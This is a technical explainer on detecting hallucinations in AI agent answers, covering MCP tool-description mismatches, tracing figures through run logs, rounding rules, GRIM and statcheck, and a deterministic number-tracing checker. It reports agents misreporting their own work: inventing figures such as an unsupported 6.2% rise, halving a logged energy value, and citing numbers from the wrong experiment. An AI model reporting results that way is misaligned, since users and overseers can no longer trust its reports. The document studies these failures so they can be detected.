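# Detecting likely hallucinations in deployed AI agents: figures without sources, inaccurate tool descriptions and conflicts with reference data

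## The three faults and the record an agent leaves

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reads the results and then writes an answer or takes an action. Its tools are ordinary programs, such as a database query, a web search or a function that sends an email. People act on the answers, often without seeing the tool calls behind them, and some of the answers contain hallucinations. Researchers use "hallucination" to mean either a claim that the agent's evidence does not support or a claim that contradicts the facts. Much of the trouble with automated detection comes from confusing the two.

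Automated checks on agents look for three faults. The first is an answer that contains an exact figure no record supports. The second is a mismatch between a tool's code and the description the model used to learn what the tool does. The third is a claim that conflicts with reference data, meaning records or documents that an organization treats as authoritative and keeps separate from the agent's output. A check that finds one of these faults flags the claim or tool description as needing attention, but the agent's statement may still be true.

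### From tool description to answer

The model has to learn which tools exist before it can call any. The common standard for offering tools to models is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). MCP's main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month when its current version was released in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

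Under MCP, a server offers tools to a client inside the application that hosts the model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the MCP specification, describes how they communicate. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's unique name, plain-language description and input schema, which lists the parameters and their types. Once the model has picked a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. The server runs the code and returns text, structured data or both, and sets `isError` to true if the tool failed. The client passes the result to the model, which either calls another tool or writes its answer.

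*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) represents such a run as a sequence of units (c, a, o), where c is a thought, a is an action (the tool call) and o is an observation (what the tool returned). Its 693 runs average 7.6 steps, and errors carry over from one step to later ones. In one run, a mistaken definition in the first step became an argument to a tool and ended up in the final answer.

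*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that MCP does not enforce agreement between a tool's description and its code, even though the host application forwards the description straight to the model, which relies on it to decide when and how to use the tool. An automated comparison of 10,240 MCP servers in the same paper found substantial mismatches in about 13%. A server can also publish an output schema, which fixes the form of its results but does not protect against missing data. If a tool returns only 100 of 1,240 orders, the result still fits the schema for a list of orders.

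### What the run log holds

The run log is the stored record of one run. Ideally it contains the instructions, tool calls, tool results, files written and final answer, but real logs are often incomplete. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes logging the whole run from logging each call, and treats the prompts, arguments and returned results as a further kind of content that a system may not record. A log that records only the start and end of each run can't be used to check a figure.

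OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, defines fields for a tool call's identifier, arguments and result. But OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* mark the full message history, including tool results, as "Opt-In", so logs recorded with the default settings may lack this history. The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that clients log tool usage for audit. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), another survey, identifies the lack of a unified format for such records as a central open problem.

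A useful log also preserves the tool description as it stood during the run, because MCP servers may change their tool lists over time and a tool's name does not show what description the model received. It also keeps each tool result as the model received it, which can differ from what the tool returned. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) covers 720 runs of one deployed agent system, in which the software between tool and model shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, about a third. One field in those results reached the model in 4.7% of 742 calls, while another reached it in 99.3%. A checker that reads the full results may find support for a figure in text the model never saw.

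An error can be hard to find even in a complete log. Liu and colleagues asked 13 models to name the step responsible for a wrong answer, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 41.1% right. On errors in tool use, the five proprietary models averaged 11.6%. Those models date from 2025, and the figures describe hard cases because the benchmark excludes runs on which four model judges fully agreed.

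### An order report with all three faults

An invented case shows how the faults combine. A shop's MCP server has a tool that should return every order in a date range, but it returns only the first 100 rows, along with the total number of matching orders. A manager asks an agent for the average order value in March, and the run's log contains the following.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Tool description | `list_orders`: "Returns all orders in a date range." Inputs: start date, end date |
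| Tool call | `list_orders`, March 1 to March 31 |
| Tool result | 100 order rows; total count: 1,240 |
| Final answer | "Average order value in March was $84.37, up 6.2% on February, across 1,240 orders." |

A claim is one statement that can be checked on its own, and this answer contains three. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) analyzes a similar sentence, "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline". A user who believes this sentence is trusting that the agent called the email service, that the service returned three results, and that the emails are about the deadline. Any one of these can be false even if the others are true.

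The order report's average of $84.37 is correct for the 100 rows returned, but the finance ledger's average for March is $79.10. The report's count of 1,240 orders for March matches both the tool result and the ledger. The 6.2% figure appears in no record, and the agent never requested February's orders.

| Claim | Tracing the figure through the log | Comparing the tool's description with its code | Comparing with the ledger |
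|---|---|---|---|
| Average of $84.37 | Passes: the mean of the returned rows | Flags the tool: "all orders" against a limit of 100 | Flags: $79.10 |
| Up 6.2% on February | Flags: no record and no calculation | No verdict: no tool produced it | Verdict only if the ledger covers February |
| 1,240 orders | Passes: the total count | No fault in the count | Passes |

The $84.37 matches a tool result to the cent, but as the average for March it is $5.27 too high. The 1,140 orders that the tool left out average about $78.64. The fault is in the figure's binding, meaning the entity, concept, period, unit and scope it refers to. The agent presented the average of 100 orders as the average of all 1,240. A careful reader of the log could catch this without the ledger, by noticing 100 rows next to a count of 1,240. A check that only looks for the number and repeats the arithmetic will miss it.

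### Unsupported and false

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, give the distinction between unsupported and false a formal shape. Let R be the reference text and c a claim in an answer. R ⊨ c means that the reference gives sufficient evidence for the claim, and R ⊨ ¬c that it contradicts the claim. R ⊭ c, the absence of sufficient evidence, is a weaker condition than contradiction. Two criteria for calling an answer a hallucination follow:

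- **Faithfulness:** some claim c in the answer has R ⊭ c.
- **Factual correctness:** some claim c in the answer has R ⊨ ¬c, or c is a specific, checkable claim and is untrue.

A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference counts as a hallucination when judged by faithfulness, but not when judged by factual correctness.

For an agent, the natural R is the evidence from its own run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) scores an output by the share of its checkable claims that the retained evidence supports. It also warns that matching numbers is not enough, because a log may contain both an account's value and its limit, and the output can still wrongly claim that the account exceeded the limit.

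Support and truth vary independently, so there are four combinations.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | "The shop took 1,240 orders in March." The tool result contains the count and the ledger agrees. | "The archive holds 20 documents from 1920." The tool printed "Found 20 document(s)"; 4,772 match. |
| **Unsupported** | "Up 6.2% on February", if finance later puts February's average at $74.48. | "Up 6.2% on February", if finance later puts it at $81.00, which makes March a fall of 2.3%. |

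In the bottom row, the agent's evidence is the same in both cells, and only February differs. *SilentProbe* (2026) recorded a case of this kind, in which a data tool returned nothing and the agent answered that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies", a figure from the model's training and not from the data source. Of 94 runs that ended on an empty result, 12% produced an invented figure, though most responses hedged. Such a figure may be roughly right, but the user can't tell whether it is.

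The example in the supported but false cell comes from a real system. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive whose date search fetched at most 20 documents and reported that count as the number found, without mentioning the rest. Unlike the invented order tool, it gave no total that might have alerted a reader. Jeffries then wrote false answers that took this and other incomplete tool outputs at face value, and had three models verify them. The models judged the answers supported all 90 times. When the tool's wording disclosed what it had left out, they rejected the same answers all 90 times. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, calls this mechanism "silent amplification", in which a valid but partial response turns into a confident claim.

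In Jeffries's test, verifiers rejected every false answer only when they had the facts missing from the tool's output and were asked whether the answer was correct, rather than whether it was supported. The test used 46 false answers that agents had actually written, with two verifiers for each and so 92 verdicts per condition. Given only the tool's output, verifiers accepted the answer in 96% of verdicts when asked whether it was supported and 98% when asked whether it was correct. Adding the missing facts reduced acceptance to 61% for the "supported" question and zero for the "correct" question. The cases came from known defects in one system, so they show how a verifier fails but can't be used to estimate how often.

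### Why a flag is a warning sign

A statement can show any of the three faults and still be correct. A figure may lack a record because nobody saved the calculation behind it or because the log has gaps. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that traces numbers in agent-written research papers to the agents' result files. Human annotators could trace most of the numbers that the checker could not certify (57% in one sample and 72% in another), so it would usually have been wrong to treat an uncertified number as made up.

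A misdescribed tool can also give a complete answer. In a week with 60 orders, the limit of 100 has no effect and the average is right. The description still needs correcting, but the flag should go on the tool, not on that week's report. In the ledger, finance may subtract refunds or book orders by payment date. The figures $84.37 and $79.10 would then measure different things, and the disagreement alone would not show which the manager wanted.

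### Four measures of a check

Flags can be wrong, so a check's accuracy needs to be measured. Suppose a check processes 1,000 claims, and people then look up every claim and find that 50 are wrong.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| Passed | 10 | 722 | 732 |
| No verdict | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| All | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of correct claims that the check flags (38 of 950, or 4%). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are right (30 of 68, or 44%). The PPV is this low despite the 4% false-positive rate because only 50 of the 1,000 claims are wrong. Recall is the share of wrong claims that the check flags (30 of 50, or 60%). Coverage is the share of all claims on which the check can reach a verdict (800 of 1,000, or 80%). Leaving out the "no verdict" row would raise recall to 75% and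 the false-positive rate to 5%, so published figures depend on whether they include that row.

They also depend on which verdict the researchers measured. Papers usually call PPV "precision", and Alfaqeeh and colleagues report it for certified numbers instead of flagged ones. Annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers the checker certified, or 92%. Their "coverage" is the share of claims certified, 23%, and leaves out claims that received any other verdict.

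All of these numbers also depend on how "wrong" is defined. In a study by Valjakka and colleagues, people checked 300 answers that the small model Mistral-7B gave to general questions and labeled 147 factually correct. When GPT-5.4 was instructed to judge faithfulness to a short reference answer, it flagged 144 of those 147, a false-positive rate of 98%. When it was instructed to judge factual correctness, it flagged 40, or 27%, but missed 17 false answers, where before it had missed none. This was the most extreme case in the study. On the same answers, the same change in instructions reduced Claude Opus 4.7's false flags from 28 to 24.

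## Finding exact figures and checking whether their digits are justified

To check the figures in an agent's text, a program first has to find them. It usually does this with a regular expression, a pattern that describes a sequence of characters, such as "digits, a point, more digits". *NumTrace* (2026), a method for auditing AI financial analysts, extracts numerical claims with such patterns and no language model, so the same report always yields the same list. The simple patterns below match four common forms, where `\d` stands for any digit and `?` makes the preceding part optional.

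| Form | Pattern | Matches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal | `\d[\d,]*\.\d+` | 84.37 | .05 (no digit before the point) |
| Percentage | `\d[\d,]*(\.\d+)?\s*%` | 6.2% | six percent |
| Currency | `[$€£]\s*\d[\d,]*(\.\d+)?` | $84.37 | USD 84 |
| Exponent | `\d+(\.\d+)?[eE][-+]?\d+` | 2.5e-4 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The order of the patterns matters because the decimal pattern also matches the "2.5" in "2.5e-4", so a program that tries it first records 2.5 when the figure is 0.00025. Partial matches can also produce wrong figures. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026), a study of invented numbers in financial summaries, gives a pattern for deciding whether a source text contains absolute amounts. Part of it looks for digits followed by "million", "billion" or "USD", and in "USD 1.3 billion" that part matches only "3 billion". This is enough to show that the text contains an amount,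 but a checker that used the matched text as the figure would be wrong by 1.7 billion.

The program should also keep the figure as the agent wrote it. Most software turns "3.50" into the number 3.5, so the checker can't detect that the agent claimed two decimal places.

Tables need extra work because a cell has no sentence around it. To interpret a cell containing "84.37", the program must join it to its row label ("March"), its column heading ("Average order value") and any note on scale. A cell that reads 1,240 means 1,240,000 in a table captioned "in thousands". *NumTrace* therefore records the scale the agent applied to a printed number as part of the figure's binding. Headings that span several columns are a common cause of errors in joining cells to their labels. A checker that skips tables may miss most of the figures in a report.

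### What the program leaves out

Many numbers in an answer don't need a source, and a program that extracts them all produces false flags. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an automated research system that links each sentence containing a number to a line in its experiment log. A verifier then compares the number with the one in the log. Across 15 papers, the verifier extracted 639 numerical claims and passed 627. Most of the 12 failures were extraction errors. The verifier had treated the "80" in "80GB GPU" as an experimental result, read the subscript *k*−1 in a formula as −1.0, and looked for evidence behind settings described in the methods sections. Manual inspection found at most two to four real mismatches, so no more than a third of the flags were correct.

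Developers can avoid such flags by excluding dates, settings and ordinary counts, but each exclusion reduces coverage.

- **Dates.** A simple rule drops every whole number from 1900 to 2099 that has no comma or currency sign. It removes "2026", but also the count in "2024 orders". Wrong deadlines and contract dates go unchecked too.
- **Settings.** Version numbers, hardware sizes and search parameters rarely need evidence. But if an agent says it searched the last 90 days and its tool call asked for 30, the log contradicts the answer and the checker never looks.
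- **Ordinary counts.** Numbers such as "three options" or "step 2" would swamp a checker. Dropping all whole numbers below 100 gets rid of them, along with the archive assistant's false count of 20 documents in Jeffries's study.

For agents, the last exclusion is probably the most harmful, because many tools return lists and many answers include a count of the items. In the order report from the previous section, a program that extracts only decimals, percentages and currency finds $84.37 and 6.2% but skips the third figure, the count of 1,240 orders. It should record that count as "no verdict", because a reader who sees no flag may assume that the program checked it. A narrower rule can recover some coverage by dropping a whole number only when a word such as "step", "version" or "page" comes before it, but someone has to maintain the list of words.

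### Missing sources and extra digits

The 6.2% in the order report has no source. Other figures have a source but state more digits than the source provides. If a tool returns a product rating of 4.6 and the agent writes 4.62, the record supports the 4.6 but not the final 2. Somebody has to find or redo the calculation behind the 6.2%, but the rating only needs to be rounded back to 4.6.

A rounding rule separates legitimate rounding from a mismatch. A figure *x* written with *d* decimals matches a record *r* if

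|*x* − *r*| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

Suppose the 100 order rows add up to $8,437.18, so their mean is $84.3718. The agent's $84.37 has two decimals, so it may differ from the mean by up to 0.005. It differs by 0.0018 and passes. An answer of $84.4 also passes, because one decimal allows a difference of 0.05. An answer of $84.38 fails because it is off by 0.0082. The rule also catches the invented digit in the rating, because 4.62 differs from the recorded 4.6 by 0.02, and two decimals allow only 0.005. An agent that shortens a recorded 4.62 to 4.6 passes.

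Some cases remain awkward. An agent that writes 4.60 for a recorded 4.6 claims an extra digit of precision, but the rule passes it because the difference is zero. Flagging the extra zero would often be a mistake, because databases commonly store 4.60 as 4.6. An agent that truncates 84.378 to 84.37 fails, although the error is harmless. The last digit in "1.2 million" counts hundred thousands, so the program has to allow a difference of 50,000. If an agent writes "1,200 orders" for 1,240, the rule allows a difference of only 0.5 and flags the figure, although most readers would take it as a round number.

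*ScientistOne* uses a looser test that accepts any number within 5% of the logged value. For a record of $84.37, it would accept anything from about $80.15 to $88.59. This wide tolerance avoids false flags on rounded figures, but it would also pass a reported accuracy of 94% when the logged value is 91%. The system's pass rate of 98.1% therefore shows that its numbers were close to the logged ones, but not whether their digits were right.

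Calculations can add unjustified digits even when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose an analytics tool reports that 3.3% of the shop's visitors placed an order in March, and the agent wants the number of visitors. It divides 1,240 orders by 0.033, gets 37,575.76 and writes "37,576 visitors". The order count is exact, but the tool gave the rate to only two digits, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3.25% to 3.35%. Repeating the division at both ends gives the range that the evidence allows:

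- 1,240 ÷ 0.0335 = 37,015
- 1,240 ÷ 0.0325 = 38,154

The agent's division gives 37,576 visitors, but because the inputs were rounded, the possible answers span more than 1,100 visitors. Even the second digit is uncertain, so "about 38,000" would be fair. A checker that only repeats the division will get 37,576 again and pass it, so it also has to calculate how much the rounding could change the result.

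A simpler rule of thumb limits the result of a multiplication or division to as many digits as its least exact input has. The rule works here but is too strict for averages. The shop knows each order's price to the cent, so the mean of 100 prices can legitimately have four decimals. A checker that allowed an average no more decimals than its inputs would wrongly flag $84.3718.

### Checks that need no source

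Some figures are impossible whatever the records contain. Nick Brown and James Heathers devised the GRIM test ("granularity-related inconsistency of means") to detect such figures in psychology papers. The mean of *n* whole numbers is always a whole number divided by *n*. If 20 people answer a question with whole numbers from 1 to 7, the mean must be a multiple of 0.05. A reported mean of 3.47 would require a total of 69.4. The nearest possible totals, 69 and 70, give means of 3.45 and 3.50, so no set of 20 answers has a mean of 3.47.

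GRIM loses power as the sample grows. With 20 answers, only 20 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so a mean with a random ending has an 80% chance of failing. With 100 or more answers, every two-decimal ending can occur, so the test can't detect any errors. *The GRIM Test* reports a trial on 260 recent articles from leading journals, of which only 71 had means that the method could test. Of these, 36 had at least one mean that appeared inconsistent, including 16 that had several.

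A mean that seems impossible can still be correct. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, the total might be 66 from 19 answers, which gives a mean of 3.47. The error is then in the sample size stated for that question. GRIM doesn't apply to the order report, because the mean of 100 prices in cents can take any two-decimal value.

Statcheck, a free program for the statistical language R, does a similar job for p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and it follows from two other numbers that papers usually print, the test statistic and its degrees of freedom. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, describe how it works:

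1. Statcheck converts the article to plain text.
2. It searches for results in the exact style of the American Psychological Association, such as "*t*(37) = −4.93, *p* < .001".
3. It recalculates the p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom.
4. It flags the result if the two p-values disagree, and marks the error as gross if the recalculated value changes whether the result counts as significant at .05.

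The comparison allows for rounding in the same way as the visitor example. Statcheck accepts "*t*(28) = 2.0, *p* < .05", even though the p-value recalculated from 2.0 is .055, because a printed 2.0 could stand for any value from 1.95 to 2.05. Those values give p-values from .0613 down to .0498, and part of that range is below .05.

Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on 258,105 p-values and found that 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent. About half of the articles with results the program could read had at least one inconsistency. Human researchers wrote those articles, so an inconsistent p-value in an agent's report is worth rechecking but is hardly evidence that the agent made it up.

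The study also compared statcheck with a manual search of 49 articles. Using strict pattern matching, statcheck read 67.5% of the 1,148 results that people had found. It missed 201 because another number appeared between the test statistic and the p-value, and 150 because they were in tables. It flagged 7.2% of the results it read, compared with 4.3% in the manual check. Part of the gap came from 11 results printed as "*p* = .000", which statcheck counts as wrong because a p-value can't be exactly zero. The rest came from 11 p-values that researchers had properly adjusted for running several tests.

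The same kind of arithmetic works on any answer that prints a count, a total and a percentage. Li and Liu's own paper provides an example: its appendix lists 15 flagged outputs out of 240 and gives the share as 5.4%, but 15/240 is 6.25%. Another table has 5.8%. The check shows that the numbers don't fit together, and someone still has to find out which one is wrong. (The subtotals also add up to 15, which suggests that the percentages are at fault.)

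Consistent numbers can still be invented. An agent that never ran an experiment could write "*t*(28) = 2.50, *p* = .02", and statcheck would pass it because the p-value fits the test statistic. The agent could also report a mean of 3.45 from 20 answers that nobody gave. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that checks like GRIM and statcheck test only whether reported numbers agree with each other. To learn whether a number came from the run it describes, a checker has to trace it to that run's records.

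### Flags on correct figures

Li and Liu tested how well automated patterns find invented numbers when a source text is available. They had three versions of a small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, summarize 240 financial texts, 160 synthetic and 80 from companies' annual reports. Half of the texts contained no absolute amounts. One version was the original model, another was trained further on 1,000 examples of financial writing, and the third was trained further on 3,500 examples that also included finance questions and calculations. None of the versions used tools, but checking a summary against its source resembles checking an agent's answer against a tool result.

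The study sorts unsupported claims by how hard they are to detect. "Overt" claims are amounts with a currency marker, such as "USD 1.3 billion", which pattern matching can find. "Covert-explicit" claims are large amounts without a marker, such as "3.3 billion", so the program has to extract the number and look for it in the source. "Covert-implicit" claims suggest a quantity without stating an amount, as in "revenue increased", and detecting them requires some understanding of the sentence. The study also puts unsupported percentages in this group.

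| Share of outputs flagged | Overt | Covert-explicit | Covert-implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6% | 4% | 18% |
| Trained on financial writing | 83% | 35% | 4% |
| Also trained on questions and calculations | 91% | 46% | 13% |

(The abstract gives 98% for the last model's overt rate, but the paper's tables and counts support 91%.)

Most of the flags on the original model's output were false. Of the 15 overt flags, 14 came from annual reports that contained amounts, and Li and Liu checked by hand and found that the model had copied those amounts correctly. The pattern matched the form "$X million" without checking whether the source contained the same value. Of the 43 covert-implicit flags, 33 came from synthetic texts without amounts, where the model had faithfully repeated descriptions such as "remained stable". The detector was supposed to clear a phrase if its key word appeared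 in the source, but Li and Liu acknowledge that this lookup depends on exact wording and doesn't account for meaning.

Two people also labeled a sample of outputs by hand. Where they agreed, the overt check flagged 7 of 54 clean outputs (13%) and missed 1 of 88 bad ones. Six of the seven false flags were on amounts copied correctly from the original model. The covert-explicit check flagged 2 of 53 clean outputs but missed 34 of 73 bad ones. The covert-implicit check flagged 9 of 75 clean outputs, eight of them faithful paraphrases, and missed 16 of 35 bad ones. These rates exclude outputs on which the annotators disagreed, so they probably make the detector look more accurate than it is.

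A false-positive rate of 13% did little harm with the two retrained models, because most of their summaries did contain invented amounts. With the original model, almost every overt flag was wrong. A developer who tunes a detector on a model that often invents amounts and then runs it on one that rarely does should expect the same problem. For overt figures, the fix is fairly simple. Before flagging anything, the detector can use the currency pattern to find the amount, convert "million" and "billion" to a common scale, and apply the rounding rule to the source.

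The models also repeated the same invented figures. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the third model's summaries, whatever the source text was about, and "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the second model's. Given a text about 142% growth in data center revenue that contained no dollar amounts, both models reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion and growth of 11% or 13%. Li and Liu call this "template injection" and suggest a warning whenever the same numerical pattern appears in more than 10% of outputs regardless of input. This check requires a large batch of answers but no source texts. It would also flag figures that correctly appear in every report, such as a tax rate.

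Training on arithmetic didn't stop the models from inventing amounts. In a separate test, a version trained only on calculations got 32% of 50 financial problems right to within 1%, while the original model got none. But the version trained on both calculations and financial writing invented more amounts than the one trained on writing alone. Li and Liu leave open whether models larger than the 7-billion-parameter ones they tested behave the same way.

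### Digit bias

Wrong digits also follow a pattern. Many real-world collections of numbers follow Benford's law, which gives the probability of a first digit *d* as log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so 1 comes first about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5%. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found a similar skew in a large collection of text used to train language models. They then gave six open models arithmetic and algebra problems whose correct answers used all ten digits equally often, and the models produced small digits too often. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits rather than the expected 10%, and the first wrong digit in an incorrect answer was even more skewed toward small values.

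Shao and colleagues traced the bias mainly to neurons in the models' last layers that favor particular digits. Switching off the 0.01% of neurons most selective for the digit 1 corrected some wrong answers but changed overall accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points in either direction. They treat this as evidence that the neurons contribute to errors, but don't claim to have shown that the training text causes the bias. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

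The finding helps explain some numerical errors but is of little use for checking a particular figure. Small first digits are often more common in real business and scientific data too, so a figure that starts with 1 is no more suspicious than one that starts with 8.

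## Tracing a figure to the record that produced it

A checker can trace a figure only if it has the files that the agent's run left behind, and few public datasets include them. Lee, Kim and colleagues released one that does in *Into the Unknown* (2026). They gave nine AI agents 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science, and each agent wrote a follow-up paper on every problem. The 135 submissions include the agents' code, logs and result files. The agents knew in advance that every number in a paper had to trace to an entry in the logs, but a language model acting as judge found 85 submissions with numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

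Such a verdict doesn't show what went wrong. The agent may have invented the number, or measured it and attached it to the wrong experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues set out to distinguish these two errors in these papers, using the tracing checker mentioned earlier and a sample of figures they traced by hand. The checker follows fixed rules and uses no language model, so it always gives the same paper the same verdicts.

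### What counts as a claim and as evidence

The checker reads the paper's LaTeX source, the text file from which typesetting software produces the finished pages. It extracts every number with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, except those with only one significant digit, which match too many unrelated records. It skips whole numbers, which reduces coverage as described earlier. For a figure in running text, it also stores the surrounding 160 characters. For a figure in a table, it stores the row label, column heading and caption.

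A checker that looks only at decimals, percentages and exponents can miss a headline result. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that removed half of a small neural network's connections and reported that the smaller network used about 596 picojoules of energy. The agent's code never produced this number. Its results file listed 1,191.4 picojoules for both versions of the network, and the agent halved that figure while writing. The checker would skip "596" because it is a whole number.

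The checker accepts as evidence only result files of the kinds that programs write, such as JSON and CSV files, logs and plain-text output. It excludes the paper, the code and the agent's notes because the agent could have typed a number into any of them without running an experiment. An early version also indexed rendered copies of the papers and the typesetting software's logs, so a figure could count as evidence for itself. Alfaqeeh and colleagues noticed the problem while labeling figures and corrected it before they drew their final test sample.

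The checker turns every number in an evidence file into a labelled record. In a JSON file, the label is the chain of names leading to the value. In a CSV file, it is the column heading plus the first few fields of the row, and in a log it is the whole line. The label also includes words from the file's path. The checker marks records as bulk data if they come from lists of more than 20 numbers, tables of more than 200 rows or log lines with more than 10 numbers. It ignores bulk data when looking for a source, because a summary figure in a paper rarely comes from a raw data dump.

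### Value matching

The simplest test asks whether the figure appears anywhere in the files. A figure *v* written with *d* decimals matches a recorded value *u* if

|λ*u* − *v*| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

This is the rounding rule from the previous section with a scale factor λ added. The factor is 1 for most figures, but for percentages the checker tries both 1 and 100, so that "8.04%" matches a recorded 0.0804.

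Value matching finds nearly every supported figure, but it also accepted 95% of the unsupported figures in the researchers' first hand-labeled sample and 87% in their second. To test it without human labels, Alfaqeeh and colleagues shifted each figure by seven units in its last decimal place, which made it certainly wrong. About 88% of the shifted values still matched something, because a research agent's files contain so many numbers that almost any plausible value appears somewhere in them.

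### Comparing the words around the number

The checker therefore also compares the words around the figure with the words in the record's label. If *C* is the set of content words in the figure's context and *E* is the set of content words in the label, the context score is

*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

The numerator is the number of words the two sets share. The denominator grows with the number of distinct words across both sets, so a long, generic log line doesn't score well just because it contains many different words.

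Suppose a figure's context has 15 content words and a record's label has six. If they share two words, there are 19 different words in total, and the score is 2 / (√19 × √15), or 0.118. If they share three, the score is 3 / (√18 × √15), or 0.183. The checker's threshold is 0.12, so three shared words are enough here and two are just too few. The checker scores every matching record outside the bulk data and keeps the highest score, *S*.

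### Ten nearby decoys

A high score can still be a coincidence. An agent that tests 50 settings may save 50 results with almost identical labels, and a wrong number that happens to equal one of them will score well. To guard against this, the checker invents ten decoys for each figure, by moving it up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in the last decimal place. For 0.8749, the decoys run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. The checker scores each decoy as if the agent had written it in the same sentence, and then calculates

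*p* = (1 + number of decoys that score at least *S*) / 11

The cutoff for *p* is 0.1, so the real figure has to beat all ten decoys. If it does, *p* is 1/11, or about 0.09, but if even one decoy matches it, *p* rises to 2/11, or about 0.18.

The checker then gives one of three verdicts:

- **Certified:** the context score is at least 0.12 and the figure beats all ten decoys.
- **Unattributed:** the value is in the files, but the figure fails the score threshold or the decoy test.
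- **Untraced:** no record matches the value, apart from any in bulk data.

Two figures from the study show the steps.

| Step | 0.8749 | 0.1000 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent reported | The "half-chain entropy" of a simulated system, in bits | The result of an encoder fed with raw sensor data |
| Records with a matching value | 2 | 24 |
| Best-scoring record | `half_chain_entropy_bits`: 0.87487 | A setting in a training configuration |
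| Context score | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Decoy test | No decoy scores as high | Makes no difference, because the score is below 0.12 |
| Verdict | Certified | Unattributed |
| Human label | Traceable | Wrong source |

The recorded 0.87487 differs from 0.8749 by 0.00003, which is within the 0.00005 that rounding to four decimals allows. Its label also repeats the words of the sentence, so this case is easy. The second figure was less clear, because one more shared word would probably have put the configuration setting over the threshold. Matching on value alone would have accepted both figures.

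### Real numbers in the wrong place

To measure how often the checker is right, one researcher labeled 256 figures from 18 submissions by hand. The team used the first 184 partly for development. The other 72 are the held-out sample, which the team drew from eight unused submissions after finalizing all the checker's settings. For each figure, the researcher saw the context and the three best-matching records and could open other files, but did not see the checker's verdict.

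| Label | Meaning | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A record has this value for the quantity the agent described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run or dataset | 47 |
| Not found | No record supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the checker extracted it wrongly | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported figures, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to something else. The sample contains more certified figures than a typical paper would, and after correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported figures have a wrong source.

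| What the agent reported | Where the value was in its files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for its proposed encoder | The standard deviation from a different test (0.0453) |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method | The result of the baseline method |
| An error of 0.144 for a control condition | The error in a different condition (0.1437) |
| A 1.57-fold overhead in quantum gates | A timing line (1.57 seconds) |

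The count of 47 does not prove that the agents measured these numbers and then misplaced them, because most deliberately wrong values also match some record. An invented number would therefore usually get the label "wrong source" too. The match for 1.57 seconds may well be a coincidence. The other rows of the table are better evidence, because the records concern the same kind of quantity and the mistakes are ones a careless writer would make. *ScientistOne* includes a clearer case from Sakana's AI Scientist-v2, another automated research system. One of that system's papers gave a score of 25.39, but the submitted code scored 22.79. The higher number came from an ablation, a test in which the agent changed one part of its method to see how much that part mattered. Four of the system's seven score mismatches arose because the writing stage took a number from the wrong stage of the research.

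The official judge's detailed verdicts on the nine agents also suggest sloppy reporting more than invention. Papers failed 52% of the judge's checks on whether they matched their code and 38% of those on whether their numbers traced to records, but only 1% of those for results typed directly into the code. Even the six figures that the annotator could not find at all may have innocent explanations. Some came from earlier literature, and others were apparently calculated during writing and never saved.

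The labels are somewhat uncertain. A second researcher independently labeled 48 of the held-out figures and agreed with the first annotator on 94% of them, but this agreement includes four labels that the first annotator revised after a review found they broke the written rules. The first annotator also relabeled 20 earlier figures without seeing the original labels, and gave the same label only 75% of the time. Every change was toward "wrong source", so the first annotator was probably a little too lenient originally.

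### How often the checker is right

The table compares the checker's parts on the 211 figures that were real claims. Every row except the first excludes bulk data. The last column gives the share of deliberately wrong values that each rule accepted.

| Rule | Figures accepted | Of these, traceable | Share of all traceable figures accepted | Wrong values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value matching | 208 | 158 (76%) | 100% | 87% |
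| Context score | 103 | 95 (92%) | 60% | 19% |
| Decoy test | 120 | 104 (87%) | 66% | 4% |
| Context score and decoy test | 85 | 78 (92%) | 49% | 1% |

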